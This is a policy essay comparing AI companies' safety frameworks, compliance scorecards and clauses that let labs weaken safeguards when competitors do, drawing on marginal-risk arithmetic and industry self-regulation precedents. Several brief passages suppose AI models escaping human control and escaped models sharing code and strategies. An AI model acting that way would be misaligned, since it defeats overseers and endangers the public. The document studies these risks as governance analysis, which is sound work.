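Amodei has also pointed to safety frameworks as an example. In an early 2025 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that Anthropic published the first one and that the other companies all followed "within a few months". He added that Anthropic sometimes follows others too.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed three months later, in December 2023, Google DeepMind after eight months, in May 2024, and Meta after 17 months, in February 2025.

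Governments applied pressure throughout. Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, two months before the first framework was published. The British government then asked leading companies to publish their safety policies ahead of its AI summit that November. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month. The timing suggests they were responding to the deadline rather than to a loss of recruits.

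The deadline was only partly effective. Three of the sixteen companies already had a framework when they signed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from seven of the other thirteen by December 2025: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. It lists none from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in the summer of 2026. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full one.

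Chinese companies offer a rough test of how widely Anthropic's example spreads. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These companies compete with Anthropic for customers, but probably not for many of the same recruits, and their government regulates them differently. If a good example and market competition were enough to spread a practice, at least one of the three would probably have published a framework by then.

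The blog post *Two Anthropics* also argues that some of the resemblance between Anthropic's framework and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind may come from large labs working separately under similar regulatory pressure. It concludes that the race-to-the-top claim is harder to falsify than it looks. This seems right, since even OpenAI's framework, the quickest to follow, came three months after Anthropic's and five months after the White House commitments. That timing fits both Anthropic's influence and regulatory pressure.

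The most plausible account is that METR supplied the idea of a safety framework and Anthropic showed that a company could adopt one. Imitation and professional contacts probably explain much of the next two frameworks, and a government deadline then seems to have prompted most of the others. Some of the pressure to adopt frameworks now comes from law, notably in California. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

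Anthropic's example still matters. The California law requires capability thresholds of the kind companies had been writing voluntarily for two years, and legislators would have found it harder to demand something no company had tried. A practice may therefore spread furthest when one company shows it is possible and a government then requires it of everyone. The use of embedded evaluators may be spreading the same way, since OpenAI promised within days to match Anthropic's plan and a White House accord soon called for similar steps across the industry.

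### Similar words, different thresholds

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updates, and eleven include protection of model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development and seven commit the company to testing that brings out everything a model can do. These last three provisions make a company more likely to find a problem and have to stop because of it, which may be why fewer companies have accepted them.

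The twelve frameworks do not all cover the same dangers. Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but does not list biological weapons among its risks. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not the automation of AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all grade biological and chemical risk as "high" or "critical". These were their definitions at the end of 2025:

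| Company | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for someone with basic relevant training to create a known threat | An expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could carry out the whole process with no human involved |
| Microsoft | Meaningful help for someone with a science education to make and deliver a known weapon, or for an expert to make and deliver a new one | Meaningful help for an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one |
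| Meta | Significant help toward a catastrophic scenario, but not enough to make it possible | The model alone makes at least one complete scenario possible |

OpenAI and Microsoft define "high" risk in roughly the same way, although OpenAI calls the person a model might help a novice and Microsoft calls a similar person medium-skilled. A model that made it much easier for someone with almost no skill to develop a known weapon would be "critical" under Microsoft's definitions but could still be only "high" under OpenAI's. OpenAI may release a high-risk model once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger, while Meta's rule is not to release one.

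xAI's biological threshold measures something else entirely. Its framework of August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model that knew exactly how to make a weapon would pass as long as it usually refused to explain. Under the other companies' thresholds, the question is what the model could enable. If xAI and OpenAI both announced that a new model was below their biological threshold, they would be making claims that no one could compare.

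This resembles the pattern among the British public organizations, which responded to the same pressure but ended up with different practices. Company A can now find the right chapter in Company B's framework, but it still can't assume that B's "critical" refers to the threshold it has in mind.

### What companies did after promising

Scorecards are the main public evidence of whether companies keep their promises. The 2023 White House commitments are a good test because sixteen companies eventually made the same eight promises. These covered red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, watermarking, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

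*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got the point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

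The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The Forum may have helped its members improve, since it publishes guidance on keeping such commitments. But the companies that founded and joined it may already have been doing this work, and data from a single point in time can't separate the two explanations. Some members also received a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, but one indicator is worth only about three percentage points, so this explains little of the gap.

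Watermarking, which marks audio and images as made by AI, is the strongest candidate for a practice that spread through shared standards. The eight companies that made audio or image models averaged 84% on it, higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of them follow the same industry standard, and six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind it. The average across all sixteen companies was higher, at 92%, because companies that made no such models got the points automatically.

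Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which has zero in one count and full marks in the other. Both figures are low for a promise companies had made to the White House more than a year earlier.

A low score can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing proof. Secrecy is reasonable for some security measures, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. High scores can overstate the effect of the promises. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. The study has no scores from before the commitments, so it can't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. Companies also got credit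 for a helpful step even when they did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and more recent. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. Staff at the institute collected public documents, news reports and test results, and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against an absolute standard in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

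| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

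"Existential safety" here means a company's preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. Even Anthropic and OpenAI scored at least a full grade lower on this than on their frameworks. The reviewers also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

If Anthropic were leading the other companies to improve their safety practices, their grades should be rising. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, only Meta's grade rose, and four fell. In the previous edition, the top performers were already pulling away from the rest, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). This is weak evidence against a strong race to the top. Between the two editions, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use and brought in a new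 reviewer, so a company's grade could fall without its conduct getting worse. Other companies might also have done worse without Anthropic's example.

Particular practices provide better evidence, and some have spread in the wrong direction. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The same four companies had also once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, though people disagree about whether that made the world less safe. Companies under competitive pressure can copy a retreat as easily as a safeguard. A respected rival's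 decision to relax a rule is useful information for a company that is unsure how much caution is enough, and it makes relaxing the rule less embarrassing.

The index depends heavily on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published safety frameworks but still got a D- in that category, largely because the reviewers gave them credit for Chinese regulation. Two of the 37 indicators measure whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company could lose marks on either without being careless with its models. The index doesn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights because they disclose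 too little about it to grade.

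## When a company may lower its safeguards because a rival has

Some AI companies' pledges to pause now depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have also each written at some point that a careless competitor might justify weaker safeguards on their own models. Under a clause like that, if company B had a weak biology filter, company A could loosen its own. A would argue that its filter no longer prevents much harm, because anyone it turns away can go to B.

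### Marginal risk and its baselines

A's argument is about marginal risk, the risk its model adds to a baseline, rather than absolute risk, the total. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1 in 1,000 a year without AI. Either company's model, with a weak filter, would raise it to 3 in 1,000, and the two together to 3.2. Compared with a world without AI, A's model adds 2 in 1,000. Compared with a world that already has B's model, it adds 0.2 in 1,000, a tenth as much.

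Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research group GovAI, consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. Catastrophes are so rare, and depend so much on circumstances, that absolute risk is very hard to estimate. They describe four possible baselines:

- What people can do on the same task without the model.
- The world at an earlier date, as with OpenAI's baseline of 2021. Anthropic gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example for its threshold on new kinds of biological weapon.
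- The company's own previous model, which shows whether an update made things worse.
- A competitor's model.

Williams and colleagues find that using a competitor as the baseline is unusual outside AI. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. The closest parallel is virus research, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many already hold may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

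### What the companies' policies allow

| Date | Policy | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", in consultation with governments |
| October 2024 to February 2026 | Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
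| February 2026 onward | Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | Take competitors' risks into account in any decision to go ahead |
| April 2025 onward | OpenAI, version 2 | Adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Make its adoption of the framework's protocols depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
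| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Adjust security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |

Anthropic's exception was very narrow at first. Its 2023 example of an emergency was a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless development, at a time when AI could help with the defense. A year later, the exception required only that another developer be on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

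Anthropic's current policy has no exception that lets it lower its safeguards because a rival has, apparently because it no longer needs one. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Because that promise was absolute, it needed an exception in case no other company made the same promise. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the promise with two lists. The first sets out what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the second contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

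If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and partly relies on marginal risk (the risk it adds to what competitors already pose) to justify going ahead, its policy requires more of its risk report. The report must also cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much that comparison mattered, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the decision, but if the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

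Anthropic introduced this procedure in version 3.0 and has kept it. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made it clearer that the company may pause in any circumstances. Later that month, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The new procedure involves more people than the old exception and requires much more explanation. But it sets no limit on how far a safeguard may fall, and it starts only after Anthropic itself judges that the industry-wide risk is high.

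OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, had no clause about competitors. The company added one on April 15, 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it the next day. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarizes the clause, but the full text is more demanding. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

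In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version by August. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the April 2025 framework to rate the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity.

OpenAI thus uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous in biology, but it can decide which safeguards the model needs using a baseline that changes over time. A model could stay above the same danger threshold for years while the safeguards OpenAI requires for it get weaker.

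Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, also did not mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025 the company added a line about them that covered the framework's protocols generally. It had removed that line by September, but it still wrote that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The September version also has a clause that allows the company to adjust its security, but this clause is narrower because it concerns protecting model weights from theft.

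Meta's rule has a different problem, because it counts a model as "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies release equally capable models, and either model could enable the scenario, neither is necessary. Both companies could then conclude that their models were below the critical level, although the scenario would have been impossible if neither model had been released. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

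### Judging the competitor

Before company A lowers its filter to match that of its rival B, it needs to know that B's model is as capable as its own, that B's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would add little to the total risk. If A is 80% sure of each premise and the three are independent, it can be only about 51% sure of all of them.

The first premise is hard to establish because companies struggle to measure even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. Uncertainty about a competitor's model can instead lead to weaker safeguards, because A has a better excuse for lowering its own if it overestimates what B's model can do. Williams and colleagues note that A may also rely on B's published claims, which can exaggerate the model's performance or come from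 tests A doesn't use.

The second premise requires A to compare its safeguards with B's, which it can only partly see. B may keep some secret so that attackers can't study them, and it may have trained its model not to give dangerous answers using a method A doesn't use. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they can hardly establish that a rival's are worse. Such comparisons can easily go wrong. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of Claude, most of the apparent gap in resistance to jailbreaks came from errors by an automated grader.

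A company that misjudges its rivals' safeguards will probably think them weaker than they are. Its staff know all their own precautions but see only some of a rival's, and the company saves money if they conclude that the rival is careless. It also needs only one careless rival to justify lowering its own safeguards, so the more rivals it examines, the more likely it is to find one that it wrongly judges careless.

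### Whether matching a competitor adds little risk

Suppose A has judged B correctly. Whether A's filter still matters depends on the kind of harm.

For deliberate misuse, a rival's weaker safeguards can justify company A in removing its own only if nearly every attacker would switch to the rival's model. Suppose 100 people try to get help with a weapon from A's model, and its filter stops them all. If 70 of them then get that help from rival B's model, removing A's filter would raise the number who get help from 70 to 100.

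Some attackers might not know that B's model would help them, since A's may be better known and B has no reason to advertise a weak filter. OpenAI's promise to announce any change is good for accountability, but attackers could also learn from an announcement which competitor has weak safeguards and that OpenAI's are about to get weaker. Other attackers might know about B's model but find it hard to use, particularly if they had to run an open-weight model on their own machines. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, though not all.

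Even the 70 who switched might gain from having both models. One model may be better at planning and the other at finding out why an experiment failed, so an attacker with both could do more harm than with either alone. A's argument requires that a second risky model give an attacker no extra help, and Williams and colleagues consider this the least likely of the conditions it needs.

A company can't justify lowering its safeguards by pointing to a rival's when the harm grows with the number of users, as it does with bad health advice or encouragement of suicide. If weak safeguards cause one serious injury per million users, and company B has 100 million users, B's model causes 100 injuries. If company A adopts the same safeguards for its 300 million users, the total rises to 400, because B's model wouldn't have hurt A's users unless they also used it.

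It fails for loss of control too. Suppose B's model has a 1% chance of escaping human control and causing a disaster. If A's model has the same chance and the two are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%.

A has added 0.99 percentage points to the total risk. It would have added 1 point if B's model had been perfectly safe, so B's carelessness gives A almost no excuse. Ten such models would give a 9.6% chance. Companies use similar methods and could make the same mistake, so the risks may not be independent, which would lower the combined figure. But Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might exchange code and strategies and become harder to control, which would make the total worse than independent risks imply.

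A's argument is most convincing for safeguards against the theft of model weights. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing A's, so Google DeepMind's September 2025 clause is fairly reasonable on this point. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also appears to allow companies to compare their models with open ones when deciding on security. It is less clear whether the code allows this for other safeguards.

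A company that relies on marginal risk to justify weaker safeguards may still be legally responsible for the harm that results. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who gets a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have died anyway, but some courts would hold every owner liable. An AI company that removed a safeguard it had adopted against a known danger would also find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

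### How small increases add up

A company could judge every premise correctly and still become much less safe over several years. Suppose A allows itself to relax a safeguard whenever the change adds no more than 10% to the current risk. After one revision the risk is 1.1 times the original. The next revision starts from that higher figure, and after ten the risk is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times what it was at the start. Every step complied with the rule. If A had always compared itself with the original level, the risk could never have gone above 1.1 times that level.

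Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heated water. When several companies each consider only the small risk they add, the total risk can rise even if none of them revises its safeguards often.

Anthropic's reporting rules partly protect against a gradual increase in risk through small revisions. Each risk report, due every three to six months, must describe how safeguards have changed since the previous report and what the changes mean for the overall risk. Ten small revisions, one per report, would take between two and a half and five years, and each comparison would show only part of the increase. But each report must also estimate the absolute risk that remains for each type of threat. Readers can compare these estimates over the years if the estimates are good, but the companies themselves find them difficult to make.

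OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would keep two companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, if both followed it and judged each other correctly. Suppose OpenAI's filters let through 5% of dangerous requests and B's let through 20%. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, it could weaken its filters to let through 19%, nearly four times as many as before. But B could not then weaken its own filters under the same rule, because OpenAI's would still be stronger.

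If the companies judge each other too harshly, their safeguards can keep getting weaker. Suppose both start with a 5% failure rate, and each overestimates the other's rate by a fifth. They take turns setting their own rate 5% below that estimate, so each believes it is the more careful company. The rate then rises by 14% at every turn, because 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14. After ten turns it is about 18.5%, and neither company thinks it has broken the rule. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation, which is supposed to prevent such errors, but its framework doesn't explain how it would confirm what a competitor has done.

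The rule is also weaker when a third company defects. Suppose company C has no such rule and releases a model whose filters let through 60% of dangerous requests. OpenAI could then weaken its own filters until they let through just under 60% and still be more protective than C, though far less protective than B. OpenAI might decide against this because of the overall risk, but the requirement to stay more protective than C would not prevent it. If B had a similar clause, it could make the same change at the same time. The least careful company would in effect set the standard for the others, and Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could cause safeguards to fall suddenly in this way.

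Lowering a safeguard would not punish C the way racing punishes a defector in the repeated game. If A and B drop their biology filters, C loses little and may gain, since A and B can no longer advertise that their models are safer.

The decline could also be hard to reverse. If C had released an open-weight model, nobody could recall it, so the baseline would stay where C had put it. If C sold access instead, it might repair its filter a month later, but OpenAI's clause does not require OpenAI to restore its own safeguards then.

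### How drift goes unnoticed

The risk could more than double without employees at A objecting. Research on the normalization of deviance, an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the *Challenger* disaster, explains how. The people who approved the shuttle launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. Barkett and colleagues contrast the normalization of deviance with the view that disasters come from managers who knowingly trade safety for profit.

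Barkett and colleagues identify two causes of this kind of drift besides the pressure to launch and the run of safe flights before the *Challenger* disaster. Divisions within an organization keep warnings from reaching people who could act on them, and overseers become too close to the people they oversee.

Of their cases, the Boeing 737 MAX is the closest to a clause about competitors, because Boeing developed it in response to one. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify the existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The modified plane had larger engines, so Boeing added software to correct its handling. At first the software was a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more control over the plane and made it depend on a single sensor, and each change came with an assessment that it was acceptable. In 2018 and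 2019, two planes crashed after faulty readings caused the software to repeatedly push their noses down.

A clause about competitors could produce a similar series of approvals at an AI company. Someone at A who wanted to keep the biology filter would have to prove that it still reduced the total risk despite B's model, which is very hard. Once A had weakened the filter, each month without an attack would seem to confirm the decision, even though a quiet period is poor evidence about a rare disaster. If ten revisions had raised the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 2.6%, the chance of a year without one would have fallen only from 99% to 97.4%.

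Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail that found these dynamics in every industry. AI companies are probably vulnerable too, though the review can't show how fast their standards would fall. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies treat earlier releases as precedent rather than proof that a new model is safe, and gather new safety evidence for each more capable generation. A could also compare every proposed change with the safeguards it started with. After a second 10% increase, it would then have to defend a total increase of 21%.

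### The argument that restraint alone makes things worse

The companies' best argument is that a careful company can make the world more dangerous by holding back alone. Anthropic gives this as its main reason for version 3.0, arguing that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Amodei adds that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first.

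Suppose companies A and B are racing to build a very powerful system, and how dangerous it is depends on which company gets there first. A's system would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and B's a 10% chance, and each company is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 6%. If A drops out, the risk rises to 10%. On these figures, Anthropic is right that A should stay in the race.

They don't show that A should weaken its safeguards to go faster. If doing so raised the risk from A's system to 4%, A's chance of winning would have to rise from 50% to more than 67% before the overall risk fell. Many safeguards can't affect speed that much. A filter on answers about biology costs money and annoys some customers, but it hardly slows research on the next model. Anthropic seems to accept this distinction, since it plans to keep its biological-weapons protections whatever its competitors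 do. Its argument supports refusing to promise an indefinite unilateral pause much better than it supports the exception in its earlier policies, which covered required safeguards in general.

The argument also depends on A being right that B is the more dangerous company. If B's system would really have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 3% while A keeps its safeguards and 4% if A weakens them, no matter how much faster A goes. B's managers may be making the same argument about A, since any company can tell itself that the world is safer if it wins, though at most one can be right that it is the safest.

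How much a careful company loses also depends on how long it holds back. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. A company that expected to lose its influence by pausing alone, however briefly, would probably not have started. But a six-week delay is much shorter than the open-ended halt that Anthropic's earlier policy could have required.

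Anthropic can reply that a conditional promise is more useful than an absolute one it would eventually break. If one company will hold back only when its rival does, the rival has a reason to hold back too, as in the assurance game. Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors' risk reduction follows this idea, but it applies only if there is strong evidence that *all* competitors that have "highly capable" models, or soon will, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. One secretive competitor would release Anthropic from the commitment. If the condition covered five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing the evidence, it would be met only about 33% of the time.

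Anthropic's commitments may soon matter, because it said in the autumn that it had met the AI research threshold, which also defines a "highly capable" model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic based that finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is clearly in the lead also covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop", so the commitment could apply before any such model exists. Anthropic would then have to decide whether it was clearly in the lead. If a competitor was close behind with weaker safeguards, the commitment would not require Anthropic to wait.

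## What happens to a company that breaks the norm

If company B breaks a norm, company A gains little by dropping its own safeguards in return, since that would endanger the public and might help B. A needs a response that penalizes B but does less harm than the breach.

### The sanctions rivals can use

A's easiest option is to criticize B publicly. A needs nobody's permission and can do it the day its staff find the problem. Criticism can hurt a company that wants a reputation for caution or is about to ask investors for money, but it hardly affects one whose customers like it for ignoring critics. If A objects to every model B releases, people will start to treat its complaints as marketing.

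A can only tell B's recruits and customers what B did and hope that some of them leave. Researchers can often judge the complaint for themselves, and losing even a few of them might hurt B. Customers mostly react to faults that affect them. A bank might drop a model that insults its clients, but a weak biology filter does the bank no harm, and the bank may even like a model that refuses less.

Companies that distribute other companies' models can do a little more. Microsoft, which also builds its own models, sells xAI's Grok 4 through its cloud service. Its catalog page, *Grok 4*, warns customers that Microsoft found the model "less aligned" than others it had evaluated and offered in the same way, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. A seller's warning is more credible than one from a competitor with nothing to lose, but Microsoft was still selling the model when it gave this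 one.

Companies could also stop sharing information with B. B would then lose the warnings that the Frontier Model Forum's members give each other. The public would be worse off too, because if A knows a trick that defeats B's filter and doesn't tell B, attackers can keep using it. It would be safer for the forum to withhold something like a vote on new standards. Neither penalty would affect a company that never joined, and jointly excluding a competitor may be illegal.

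An insurer that learned about the weak filter could charge B more or refuse to cover it. B would then lose money without anyone having to persuade the public, but A has no influence over B's premiums unless they share an insurer.

Reporting B to the government may be the strongest sanction, because officials can sometimes compel a company to act. It works only if B has broken a law, or at least if an official has the power and the will to intervene. A also has to trust that official. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described concerns about the independence of the Commerce Department's AI safety center, whose staff were informally reporting to a White House office. If companies think the outcome depends on political favor, A may hesitate to report a well-connected rival, and B may dismiss a fair finding as politics.

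### Why lasting groups punish in steps

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that managed a shared resource themselves, some of them for centuries. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) covers mountain pastures in Switzerland, village forests in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The farmers on an irrigation canal face something like the prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by taking water out of turn, but if they all do it, the system breaks down. Ostrom compared groups that lasted with groups that failed, and identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to share.

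Members monitored each other, or hired monitors who answered to them. This often took little extra effort because it was part of the work. When farmers took turns at a canal, the next farmer in line was already waiting there and could see whether the current one took too long.

Another was that punishments started small and grew. A first offense might bring a fine far too small to deter a determined cheat, while a repeat offender could pay far more or lose access altogether. Ostrom's explanation is that most members were willing to follow the rules as long as others did. After a small fine, the offender knows that somebody noticed, and everyone else is reassured that they aren't the only ones obeying. A small fine also allows for mistakes and emergencies, much as a short punishment in a repeated game keeps one false alarm from ending cooperation.

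AI companies lack several of the conditions that Ostrom found:

- Clear membership. The farmers knew who had a right to the water. Chinese developers and many companies that release open-weight models are outside the AI industry's main safety arrangements, but their models affect the same public.
- Cheap monitoring. A can test B's released model, but it can't watch B's internal work in the course of doing its own.
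- Graduated penalties. There is very little between a critical post and a complaint to the government.
- A quick way to settle disputes. If A thinks B's filter is too weak and B disagrees, they have no agreed body to decide between them.

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, so they meet another of Ostrom's conditions, which is having a say in their own rules. But a small first fine only makes sense if everyone can survive the first offense. People can survive stolen irrigation water or a late safety report, but they might not survive a model that escapes human control, so a norm against that needs checks before anyone breaks it.

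The farmers also expected to share the canal with the same neighbors for decades, and a dry canal hurt all of them. A company that hopes to win the AI race outright has less reason to care how its rivals will regard it in ten years. And most of the people a biological attack would kill do not belong to the group that sets the penalties.

### Responsible Care: a program without sanctions

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with almost no penalties. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in the United States in 1988 and required every member to take part. Members accepted a set of principles and six codes of practice on subjects such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency planning. They reported their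 own progress to the association. The association could expel a member that fell short, but in practice it relied on persuasion.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Larger American plants must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency whether or not they belong to the association, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. Their data covered about 3,600 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business, which showed whether a company was dirtier than its peers and whether it was catching up.

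Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong to the program. Once it was running, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a poor performer can join for the sake of its reputation and then do little.

Their result is fairly strong evidence that the program did little to reduce emissions, because its members had more room to improve. It doesn't prove that the program made its members worse, since companies chose whether to join the association, and those that joined may have had plants that were harder to clean up.

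Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two further studies in 2013, using data up to 2001. They estimated that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the program, but were about 69% less likely to have an accident. This difference makes sense because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its workers, while the neighbors bear most of the cost of pollution. If AI companies behave the same way, promises without penalties will probably do more to prevent accidents that would hurt the developer than to prevent misuse that mainly hurts other people.

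In the mid-2000s the association, by then the American Chemistry Council, began to require members to have their management systems certified by outside auditors. It also published emissions and safety figures for individual companies. People outside a company could now see when it failed, and its peers could see how it compared. This partly fixed one of the main weaknesses that King and Lenox had identified, but the auditors confirm only that a company has a process for controlling pollution, so a company with high emissions can still pass.

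### How nuclear companies police each other

American nuclear companies built a much stronger system. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The accident caused no known deaths, but it turned many people against nuclear power. The companies realized that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company operating a commercial reactor in the United States joined. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because of this shared risk.

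INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some inspectors are INPO staff, and others are experienced people on loan from other nuclear companies. They spend about two weeks watching how the plant runs, then tell its managers and the company's chief executive what they found. INPO keeps the report confidential and gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5.

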